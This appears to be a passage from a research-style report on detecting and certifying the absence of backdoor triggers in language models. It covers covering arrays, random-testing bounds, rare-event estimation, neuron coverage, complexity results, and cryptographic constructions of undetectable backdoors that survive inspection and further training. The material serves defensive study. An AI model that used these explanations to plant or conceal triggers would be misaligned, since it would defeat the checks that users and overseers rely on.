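For example, suppose six of seven classifiers call a review positive and one calls it negative. A two-word trigger can change at most two votes, which leaves a positive majority of four to three, but a three-word trigger could reverse the result. Tolerating longer triggers requires more groups, which leaves fewer words for each classifier. The film reviews in one of the tests average 19 words, so with seven groups each classifier gets fewer than three words on average. In an attack on these reviews, TextGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 17.5%, while the existing defences that Pei, Jia and colleagues tested left it above 90%.

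TextGuard's guarantee covers the predictions of classifiers that the defender has trained, and it holds whether or not the data contains a backdoor. It doesn't identify the trigger or the poisoned texts. It also can't be applied to a finished model, because the defender needs the training data and control of the training. Even a developer who has both would struggle to use it for a chatbot. The classifiers' predictions can be put to a vote because they all come from the same few labels, but seven chatbots each trained on a seventh of the words would rarely write the same reply.

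## What coverage can a finite set of tests claim?

Splitting up the training data doesn't help someone who has only the finished model, but they can still run the model on many inputs and look for misbehaviour. If they find none, what they can conclude depends on how they chose the inputs. They could try every short string, cover every combination of a few values, or draw inputs at random. Each method supports a precise coverage guarantee, but each rests on different assumptions about the trigger and can rule out a different amount.

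### Every short string

Testing every string up to a certain length assumes nothing about how the trigger works. But the guarantee depends on the test conditions, so a complete statement has to list them. For example, it might say that no string of one or two tokens from this vocabulary, appended to any of these 50 prompts, raises the behaviour score to τ. Establishing that would take one GPU about two months, and the result would not show what the same strings do with other prompts or in other positions.

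Long inputs seem to reduce the number of tests needed. An input of 100,000 tokens contains 99,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 1.024 billion possible pairs, so about 10,240 inputs could contain them all. A de Bruijn sequence arranges the tokens in a loop in which every pair occurs exactly once. For the letters a, b and c, one such loop is aabacbbcc. The tester can cut the loop for the whole vocabulary into inputs that overlap by one token.

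Packing reduces the number of inputs but not the number of tokens. The 10,240 inputs still add up to a billion tokens, which take at least 28 hours to process at 10,000 tokens per second, the same time as testing the pairs one by one. Packing saves time when the tester has to read the model's replies. Generating a 50-token reply to each pair separately would take two months, while generating one for each packed input would add less than a minute to the 28 hours. If a packed input caused misbehaviour, the tester could find the responsible pair in about 17 more runs by repeatedly halving the input. For triples, the packed text would have 33 trillion tokens, which one GPU would need 104 years to process.

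The shortcut also depends on the strong assumption that the trigger fires anywhere in the input, whatever text surrounds it. Without that assumption, one clean reply can't rule out all 99,999 pairs. Real triggers often depend on their surroundings, as Jane Street's Game of Life board and the triggers in Bhasin and colleagues' tests did. In a packed input, a pair may have tens of thousands of random tokens on either side.

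Pairs that set off the behaviour by accident are also a problem. If one pair in 100,000 did this, about 63% of the packed inputs would contain at least one, and the tester would have to track down each of them.

### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have many settings, and they often solve it with covering arrays. In a small example from *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* (Simos, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), three on-off settings have eight combinations, but four tests (000, 011, 101 and 110) are enough to try every pair of settings in all four joint states.

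A covering array of strength t is a table with one row for each test and one column for each position. For any t columns, every combination of t values appears in at least one row. Testing every state of a system with 34 on/off switches would take about 17 billion tests, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 tests cover every combination for any four.

If each position can hold V values, any t columns have Vᵗ possible combinations. Each row contains only one of them, so the array needs at least Vᵗ rows to cover them all.

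The number of columns matters much less. A random row contains a given combination with probability 1/Vᵗ, so each batch of Vᵗ random rows leaves about 37% of the missing combinations uncovered. Adding columns creates more combinations, but a few extra batches cover them. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) states that the number of tests needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of columns.

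Testers also need a reason to believe that a small t is enough, and for ordinary software there is good evidence. Tzanakis cites a review of 15 years of medical device recalls, in which tests of strength 2 could have detected 97% of the defects, strength 3 could have detected 99%, and strength 4 all of them. Simos and colleagues report that no known real-world fault has needed more than six interacting values. But those faults were accidents, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can make it depend on more tokens than the tester can cover.

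### Hardware Trojans

The closest precedent for a trigger search with covering arrays comes from chip security. A hardware Trojan is malicious circuitry, added to a chip during design or manufacture, that stays inactive until a certain input arrives. In *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing* (2015), Kitsos, Simos and colleagues used covering arrays to set off a Trojan in a circuit for AES-128, a standard encryption method with a 128-bit key. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos then tried many more Trojans in an AES circuit.

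A typical Trojan in these tests checked eight of the 128 key bits for a specific pattern. When the pattern appeared, a single extra logic gate switched the circuit between encryption and decryption, which made the output useless. An attacker can choose eight bits and a pattern for them in about 366 trillion ways. The defender doesn't know the choice, but can compare the chip's output with that of a trusted program.

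Voyiatzis and colleagues had a covering array for each pattern length up to eight. They also counted how many patterns the same number of random tests would miss, as far as their computing power allowed.

| Pattern length in bits | Possible patterns | Tests in the array | Patterns missed by as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 1,649 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 21,718 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 129,882 |
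| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 3.3 million |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 4.3 million |
| 7 | 12 trillion | 2,462 | not counted |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | not counted |

Each array always set off Trojans whose patterns were no longer than the array's strength, as the mathematics guarantees. The largest array set off each eight-bit Trojan between 43 and 272 times. Weaker arrays sometimes set off these Trojans too. The 720-test array guarantees coverage only for patterns of up to six bits, but it set off every eight-bit Trojan in the reported tests at least once.

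Random tests set off the Trojans about as often as the arrays did, but Voyiatzis and colleagues prefer the arrays because random tests leave some patterns untried. That is a good reason to use arrays for the shorter patterns, but not for the eight-bit ones. A random test misses a given eight-bit pattern with probability 255/256, so 17,544 random tests all miss it with probability 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰. The chance that they miss at least one of the 366 trillion patterns is below 10⁻¹⁵. Half as many random tests would probably have been enough, so the eight-bit array is larger than it needs to be.

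The method saves so much work because each test that gives a correct output rules out 1.4 trillion eight-bit patterns. A 128-bit key contains that many, one for each choice of eight positions, and the Trojan fires whenever its own eight bits match, whatever the other 120 are. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) extended the approach to identify the pattern itself from the test results. Under certain assumptions, the extended method is guaranteed to locate any trigger pattern up to a chosen length, and the paper demonstrated it for up to eight bits.

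Chip testers also have a physical reason to expect short patterns. Voyiatzis and colleagues argue that a longer pattern takes more gates, and that beyond a certain size, standard design tools and tests easily detect the extra circuitry. For patterns too long for covering arrays, SBA Research (2022), an Austrian security institute, relies on those established tests. Defenders of language models don't have this advantage, because someone who poisons training data can lengthen a trigger by adding a few tokens to each document without changing the model's size.

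### From two values to 32,000

A covering array of strength t needs at least as many tests as there are possible strings of t values. A key bit has two values, so an eight-bit pattern needs at least 2⁸ = 256 tests. With 32,000 possible tokens, pairs need at least 1.024 billion tests and triples about 33 trillion. Testers have much smaller applications in mind. Tzanakis reports that the leading online table of covering arrays goes up to 25 values and strength 6.

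What a covering array can save is the work of trying different positions. For pairs, a simple construction almost reaches the minimum. Number the tokens from 0, and round the vocabulary up to 32,003, which is a prime number, letting the three spare numbers stand for any tokens. For every two numbers a and b below 32,003, write a test whose token at position j is

a + bj,

keeping only the remainder after division by 32,003. Suppose the trigger needs token u at position i and token w at position j. In this arithmetic, exactly one choice of a and b produces both, with b = (w − u)/(j − i) and a = u − bi. So 32,003², or 1.024 billion, tests cover every pair of tokens at every pair of positions, including positions far apart. Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez (2017), in *New Covering Array Numbers*, list arrays of this size among the few cases where the exact minimum is known.

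With inputs of 100 tokens, there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 5 trillion combinations of tokens and positions. Testing them all with the array takes about four months on one GPU. But as with the packed inputs, the other 98 tokens in each test are arbitrary, so the guarantee holds only if they can't stop the trigger from working. Attention lets every earlier token influence the result, unlike a logic gate with eight input wires, which is unaffected by the other wires.

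Grouping values can make an array much smaller. Simos and colleagues show this with chmod, a Linux command that changes who may use a file. One input has 4,096 possible values and the other has 15 in their model, so covering all pairs takes 61,440 tests. But the 4,096 values are combinations of 12 yes-or-no permissions, so if each permission is a separate input, 30 tests cover all pairs.

Writing each token's number as 15 bits would not help in the same way, because the individual bits have no meaning in a language model, unlike permissions, which have separate meanings in the operating system. Recognising one particular token takes all 15 bits, so a two-token trigger is a 30-bit pattern. Covering them all takes at least 2³⁰ tests, or 1.07 billion, slightly more than before.

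A tester could instead sort the tokens into classes, such as numbers, surnames and punctuation, and use one token to represent each class. Twenty classes form 3.2 million sequences of five, which one GPU could test in about five minutes. This would detect a backdoor that reacts to any number followed by any surname. But if each class has 1,600 tokens, every sequence of five classes stands for 10¹⁶ token strings, and the test tries only one of them. The guarantee therefore covers almost none of the possible triggers made of particular tokens. Extending it to every member of a class would require a sound bound on the whole class, which nobody has for a large model.

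*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses classes of this broad kind to test image and text classifiers. It changes inputs in a few ways, each with several levels of severity, such as low, medium and high blur. With three kinds of change and six levels each, including "none", there are 216 combinations. It runs only the tests with at most two kinds of change and trains a second model to predict the rest. Its error in predicting overall accuracy for three or four simultaneous changes was below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. The method is useful for estimating how well a classifier performs in bad conditions, but it assumes that the effects of large combinations can be predicted from smaller ones. That assumption fails for an all-or-nothing trigger, which has no effect unless every part is present.

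### Random tests and the 3/n rule

Random testing supports a statistical claim. Suppose each input drawn from a distribution D causes misbehaviour with an unknown probability p, and n independent draws cause none. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are implausible, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

So after a million clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most three in a million. This requires no assumption about the model, but the draws have to be independent. If a test set contains 100 questions in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

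The bound is far too weak to rule out planted triggers. In a day, one GPU can test 864 million random five-token strings on one prompt. If all of them are clean, the bound on p is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, so about 120 trillion of the 3.4 × 10²² possible strings could still be triggers. Lowering the bound to 3 × 10⁻²³, the probability of drawing one particular string, would take 10²³ clean tests. That is three times as many as testing every string once, because random draws repeat some strings before they reach others.

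A better choice of D can help. A tester who samples common phrases from the web is more likely to hit a trigger that is an ordinary phrase. The bound then applies only to that distribution, just as the intervals Wadhwa and colleagues calculated with BEAVER apply only to the set of prompts they sampled from.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to measure rare misbehaviour with far fewer runs than the 3/n bound requires. Wu and Hilton call this task low probability estimation. In their benchmark, the rare event is that a small model ranks one particular token as the most likely next token. Each method could run the model 65,536 times and had to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which are too small to measure by plain sampling with that many runs.

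**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. Let B(x) be 1 if input x causes the event and 0 otherwise. After n draws from Q, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ B(xᵢ) D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose only one of the 1.024 billion two-token strings causes the event, so the true probability under uniform sampling is 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If Q gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, the string comes up in 1% of draws, or about ten times in a thousand. Each occurrence counts as 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰/0.01, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁸. Adding ten of these and dividing by 1,000 gives the true probability.

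Finding Q is the hard part, and it amounts to a trigger search. One of Wu and Hilton's methods treats each position separately and makes a token more likely if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's score on average. The other takes a random walk through the inputs and uses gradients to propose token swaps, much as GCG does, so it can favour tokens that work only in combination. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, where tokens probably interact more.

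**Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the output, and estimates how often more extreme values would occur. It doesn't need an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

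Suppose the event happens only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large in one sample out of 1,000. A thousand samples will probably include none where both are, but pairing the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample gives a million combinations. About one of these will have both parts large, so the estimate is one in a million. That is correct if the parts are independent. If large values tend to occur together, the true probability is higher, and if they never occur together, it is zero.

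Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it can work where search is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to be irreversible, so finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate how likely that hash is by treating the output as random.

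A planted backdoor could defeat this kind of estimate too. If the part of the network that detects the trigger is inactive on all other inputs, the recorded activations contain nothing to extrapolate from.

### When the estimate is zero

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors over many orders of magnitude. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

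p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, and it is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. But, as Parulekar and Liu point out, someone using the method in practice would not have those probabilities.

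Zeros are common for the rarest targets, where accuracy matters most, because input searches often find nothing. A tester could easily mistake a zero for a clean result. A zero from importance sampling doesn't even support the 3/n bound for D, because the samples were drawn from Q, not D.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite. The exponent α sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate. The two penalties are equal when α is about 1.5, and the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss when α is 2 and ε is zero.

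They also introduce an estimator called GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the score passes the first level in 10% of samples, and each later level in 10% of the samples that passed the previous one, the probability of passing nine levels is 10⁻⁹. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and randomly perturbs the copies to get new samples. It changes activations instead of tokens, so it avoids most of the zeros.

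The best estimator depended on how the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it penalized them about equally, GA-AMLS did better than Wu and Hilton's older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency may be preferable in a safety test.

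None of these numbers is a sound bound. Parulekar and Liu warn that GA-AMLS does not certify a model, partly because it may count activations that no text can produce. The benchmark's "true" values are also uncertain, by about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, where the reference runs contain only about four occurrences. Under uniform sampling, the probability of a single five-token trigger is more than ten trillion times smaller than 10⁻⁹.

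### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of a program's code that the tests run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test. A low figure suggests that the tests leave parts of the network unused.

High coverage doesn't mean that the tests would reveal a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when neurons A and B are both active. One test that activates only A and another that activates only B together cover both neurons, but the model behaves well on both tests.

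*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such coverage measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Altered texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than altered texts that didn't, so nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Coverage was a better guide to variety, rising with the spread of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide how new tests were created increased the number of successful attacks by less than 5%.

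Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* that jailbreak prompts activated different neurons from normal prompts. A classifier based on these differences told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%, which could help to block attacks while a model is in use. But the classifier needs examples of both kinds of prompt, and someone searching for an unknown trigger has no examples of prompts that contain it.

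Measures that count combinations of neurons would catch the case of A and B, but they quickly require too much computation. Ren and colleagues left out one such measure that applies covering arrays to the neurons in each layer. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples, and each triple has eight possible on-off states. A tester can't set neurons directly the way a chip tester can set key bits, and some of those states may never occur on any input.

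## Which triggers can no efficient search be guaranteed to find?

All the tests described so far either leave most long triggers untried or assume something about how a trigger works. No method that only queries the model can do better. Access to the weights removes that limit, but theorists have shown that for some models, even a search that uses the weights can't be both efficient and guaranteed to find the trigger. They disagree about whether this is true of models with ordinary backdoors.

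### The last untested input

Suppose a tester sees only a model's answers. The tester has run all but one of the possible inputs, and every answer was normal. These results fit both a clean model and one that misbehaves only on the remaining input. A certificate that no trigger exists would be wrong for the second model, so the tester has to run the last input too.

Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help, because every answer matches the clean model's and so gives no information about where the trigger is. Full next-token probabilities don't help either if the two models give identical ones on every input except the trigger. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state the general rule that any sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs.

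Accepting some risk of missing the trigger helps little, because m different random tests find a single trigger with probability only m/N.

This limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and faster algorithms can't remove it. A tester can avoid it only by reading the weights or by knowing something about the trigger, such as that its fragments have a visible effect.

### Does any input make the model accept?

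Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard the problem is for someone who has the weights. They considered transformer encoders, which read a whole text at once and, in this paper, output a single number. The task is to decide whether any input makes a given encoder output 1. Their results all hold if the output must instead be at least some number c, so they also apply to the trigger search f(x) ≥ τ.

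The problem is undecidable for one idealised class of encoders when the input can be any length, which means no program can always finish with the right answer for every encoder in the class. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with some types of tile, rules about which tiles may be next to each other, and a required first and last tile. The task is to decide whether some staircase-shaped arrangement, of any size, obeys the rules. No program can solve all such puzzles. Sälzer and colleagues show how to turn any of them into a four-layer encoder that reads a list of tiles and accepts only valid arrangements. A program that could tell whether each of these encoders ever accepts would therefore solve every puzzle, which is impossible.

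Real models have a limited context window, so a searcher could in principle try every input. The problem is then always decidable, and what matters is how long it takes. Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
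- **NEXPTIME** is like NP, but the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

The search for triggers of up to n tokens is in NP because one run of the encoder is enough to check a candidate string, and that run takes polynomial time. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for any class of encoders that includes their idealised ones.

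This assumes that the limit n is written as n tally marks, so the string is never longer than the problem statement. If n is written in binary, each extra digit doubles the permitted length, so just writing down a trigger may take exponential time, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete. Tally marks are the better model for chatbots because a defender can easily handle a string as long as the context window.

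A polynomial-time algorithm that finds a trigger in every such encoder that has one exists if and only if P = NP, a question nobody had settled by early December 2026. The NEXPTIME-complete version has no polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P = NP, because theorists have proved that NEXPTIME contains problems no such algorithm can solve.

Proving that a model has no trigger seems even harder. A single string can prove that a trigger exists, but no comparably short proof of absence is known. If NP ≠ coNP, as is commonly conjectured, some clean encoders have no polynomial-length proof that they are clean. The list of sets that a branch-and-bound search discards can prove that an encoder is clean, provided each bound is quick to check. For these encoders, that list would therefore have more than polynomial length, even with the best choice of sets and bounds.

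NP-completeness describes how the work grows as n grows, so it doesn't explain why five-token searches take so long. If n stays at 5, V⁵ is a polynomial in V, so trying every string counts as efficient in theory, even though it would take 106 billion years.

### Fixed precision and decoders

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable even when inputs can be any length. The encoder can distinguish only finitely many situations, so a very long input must contain stretches that could be cut without changing the output. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for encoders whose position codes repeat regularly. If such an encoder accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position codes, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

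Chatbots use decoders, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head picks exactly one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete in general. It is still EXPSPACE-hard if heads can look only at earlier positions and choose the most recent one in a tie. If they choose the earliest instead, the problem drops to NEXPTIME.

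The problem is so hard because a small transformer can check a huge counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. No context window could hold such an input, so it is not a threat in practice, but it shows that a model's size puts no useful limit on the length of its shortest trigger.

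Most of these results assume attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax, which spreads attention across positions. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether softmax makes the problem easier. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up that proves the problem is also undecidable for softmax transformers without position encodings and with no fixed limit on precision. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the general problem is also undecidable for the recurrent family that includes Mamba, so replacing attention with these models doesn't avoid the difficulty.

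### Backdoors with cryptographic protection

The results above show only that some models are hard to search, so a search might still work on every model anyone has trained. Cryptography gives attackers a stronger kind of hardness, because a scheme with a random secret key is hard to break for almost every key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and proofs. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended it to a class of deep networks. Some of these results rule out detection (deciding whether a model has a backdoor), and others rule out elicitation (finding an input that sets off the backdoor).

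| Result | Networks | Defender's access | Ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, from signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Detection and elicitation | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, from random features | Two simple kinds of network with one random layer | All weights and training data | Detection | Lattice problems are hard for one kind, planted clique for the other |
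| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers | All weights | Elicitation | The cryptography used in the model is secure |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | All weights | Detection and elicitation | None for detection, hard lattice problems for elicitation |

Digital signatures let anyone check who sent a message, but only the sender can sign it. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors or nearby points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

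The signature result is stronger in one respect than the counting argument, which needed a model with a single trigger. With the signature backdoor, the attacker can slightly change any input to get any output, so there are triggers close to every input. Yet nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some of the attacker's triggers doesn't help the defender make a new one.

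If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient and sound certifier can certify almost none of the honestly trained classifiers, even if no small change to an input could fool any of them. Suppose it could certify 90% of them. A sound certifier never certifies a backdoored classifier, so its results would distinguish honest classifiers from backdoored ones, which the undetectability theorem rules out.

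Undetectable backdoors can be easy to set off. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the lattice-based version of Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than those the key provides. A search for inputs that cause misbehaviour could succeed there, but it couldn't show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

Draguns and colleagues concede that someone with the weights may be able to detect their backdoors, though less easily than some earlier designs. But finding an input that activates one is infeasible even with full access to the model. Branch and bound therefore can't finish quickly on such a model, because it would then have found the trigger. So every sound bound that is quick to compute must be too loose to discard enough inputs for the search to finish quickly.

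Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one with nearly the same output, so it isn't a trigger in the usual sense. It could, for example, cause a false match in a system that compares images. The distribution of backdoored networks is almost the same as that of honest ones. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.01 and half the networks are backdoored, no test can classify a network correctly more than 50.5% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Honest networks also have such pairs of inputs, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing how to find them. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close.

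No result in the table gives full undetectability for ordinary chatbots when the defender has the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for pre-trained image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 result covers some language models, but it relies on program obfuscation that is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs.

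### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

All these cryptographic assumptions require P ≠ NP, and each could fail even if P ≠ NP. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which signature schemes, if any, are affected. But Goldwasser and colleagues' first result works with any secure signature scheme, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which include signatures.

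A separate set of Anthropic results from November concerns lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that some cryptography uses structured lattices, which have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make the cryptography more efficient. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices much faster once the lattices are extremely large. The cryptographic standards use lattices far too small for the algorithm to help an attacker.

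The backdoor results depend on generic lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream systems based on generic lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of the other findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. The lattice assumptions in the table therefore still stand. The lattice findings don't address planted clique, which is a problem about graphs.

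Even a successful attack on one scheme would help defenders only against backdoors that rely on it. An attacker could switch to another.

### Backdoors that a model has to learn

Critics can fairly object that we can learn little about real models from the worst-case satisfiability results, because nobody trains a chatbot to check tilings. This objection doesn't apply to the cryptographic results, which hold for almost every key. An objection to those has to address how the backdoor got into the model.

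*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. A poisoned dataset amounts to a list of inputs labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on everything else, so it has learned to classify triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

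Kaneko tested this on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the number at one secret position. Under the hard rule, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time under the easy rule, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

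The result also held for published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's for all three.

The theorem assumes, however, that the defender already has examples of triggers. That makes it useful after an incident, or when a trigger is a broad rule with many forms. If the trigger is a fixed string, no further search is needed after a single example. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor or eliciting it for the first time.

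One experiment did start without examples. The backdoor fired only if k particular strings all appeared in the prompt. Kaneko gave Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, the planted output and used it to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to see which worked. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it typically needed about three times as many. Some runs with nine strings failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and most runs failed with ten. This is encouraging evidence for one family of triggers, but no guarantee for others.

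It remains unsettled whether an efficient search can always find a five-token trigger that works only as a complete string. Poisoning can install something close to such a trigger, and anyone could learn it from examples, but a black-box search might have to test every string. Ordinary training may always leave enough of a trace in the weights to find the string efficiently, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't prove that it does. The cryptographic theorems don't rule this out, because they assume attackers who control more than the labels.

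The theorems that apply therefore depend on the attacker. An attacker who slips 250 documents into a web crawl can influence only the data, while one who publishes a finished model can also choose the weights or the random numbers used in training, and so could use the cryptographic methods.

### Conditions for the easier case

Kaneko's result applies only if the trigger rule entered the model solely through the labels of poisoned examples. It doesn't cover edited weights, rigged random numbers or training inputs optimised to carry a secret. To rely on the result, a defender would have to know how the model was trained. Inspecting the finished model isn't enough in general, because an undetectable backdoor would pass any efficient inspection.

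A developer who controls the training can check much of it directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client who pays someone else to train the model could use cryptographic proofs that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The random numbers would have to come from the client, or from several servers of which at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The client must specify the algorithm, so the method doesn't help someone who is paying for the trainer's expertise.

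Knowing how the model was trained still wouldn't give the defender a first trigger. To find one, the defender would need the model to have a property that a search can exploit, such as triggers common enough for random tests to hit one, or trigger tokens that each raise the score on their own. The defender would have to prove that this particular model has such a property, because an attacker can train a backdoor that lacks it.

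Otherwise, the proof has to come from the search itself. If branch and bound finishes with sound bounds, its certificate is valid for that model, however hard other models may be to search. The hardness results mean only that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will finish in a reasonable time. Developers might make finishing more likely by choosing a more limited architecture. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode very large counters, since their hardness proof depends on such counters.

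Some defences don't require finding the trigger. Kaneko describes a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues on defenders who only have to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They can do this efficiently whenever the possible backdoored functions are efficiently learnable. If secure obfuscation is possible, they can't do it efficiently for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that survives it. Further training may not help, because an attacker can make the signature-based backdoors survive gradient descent.
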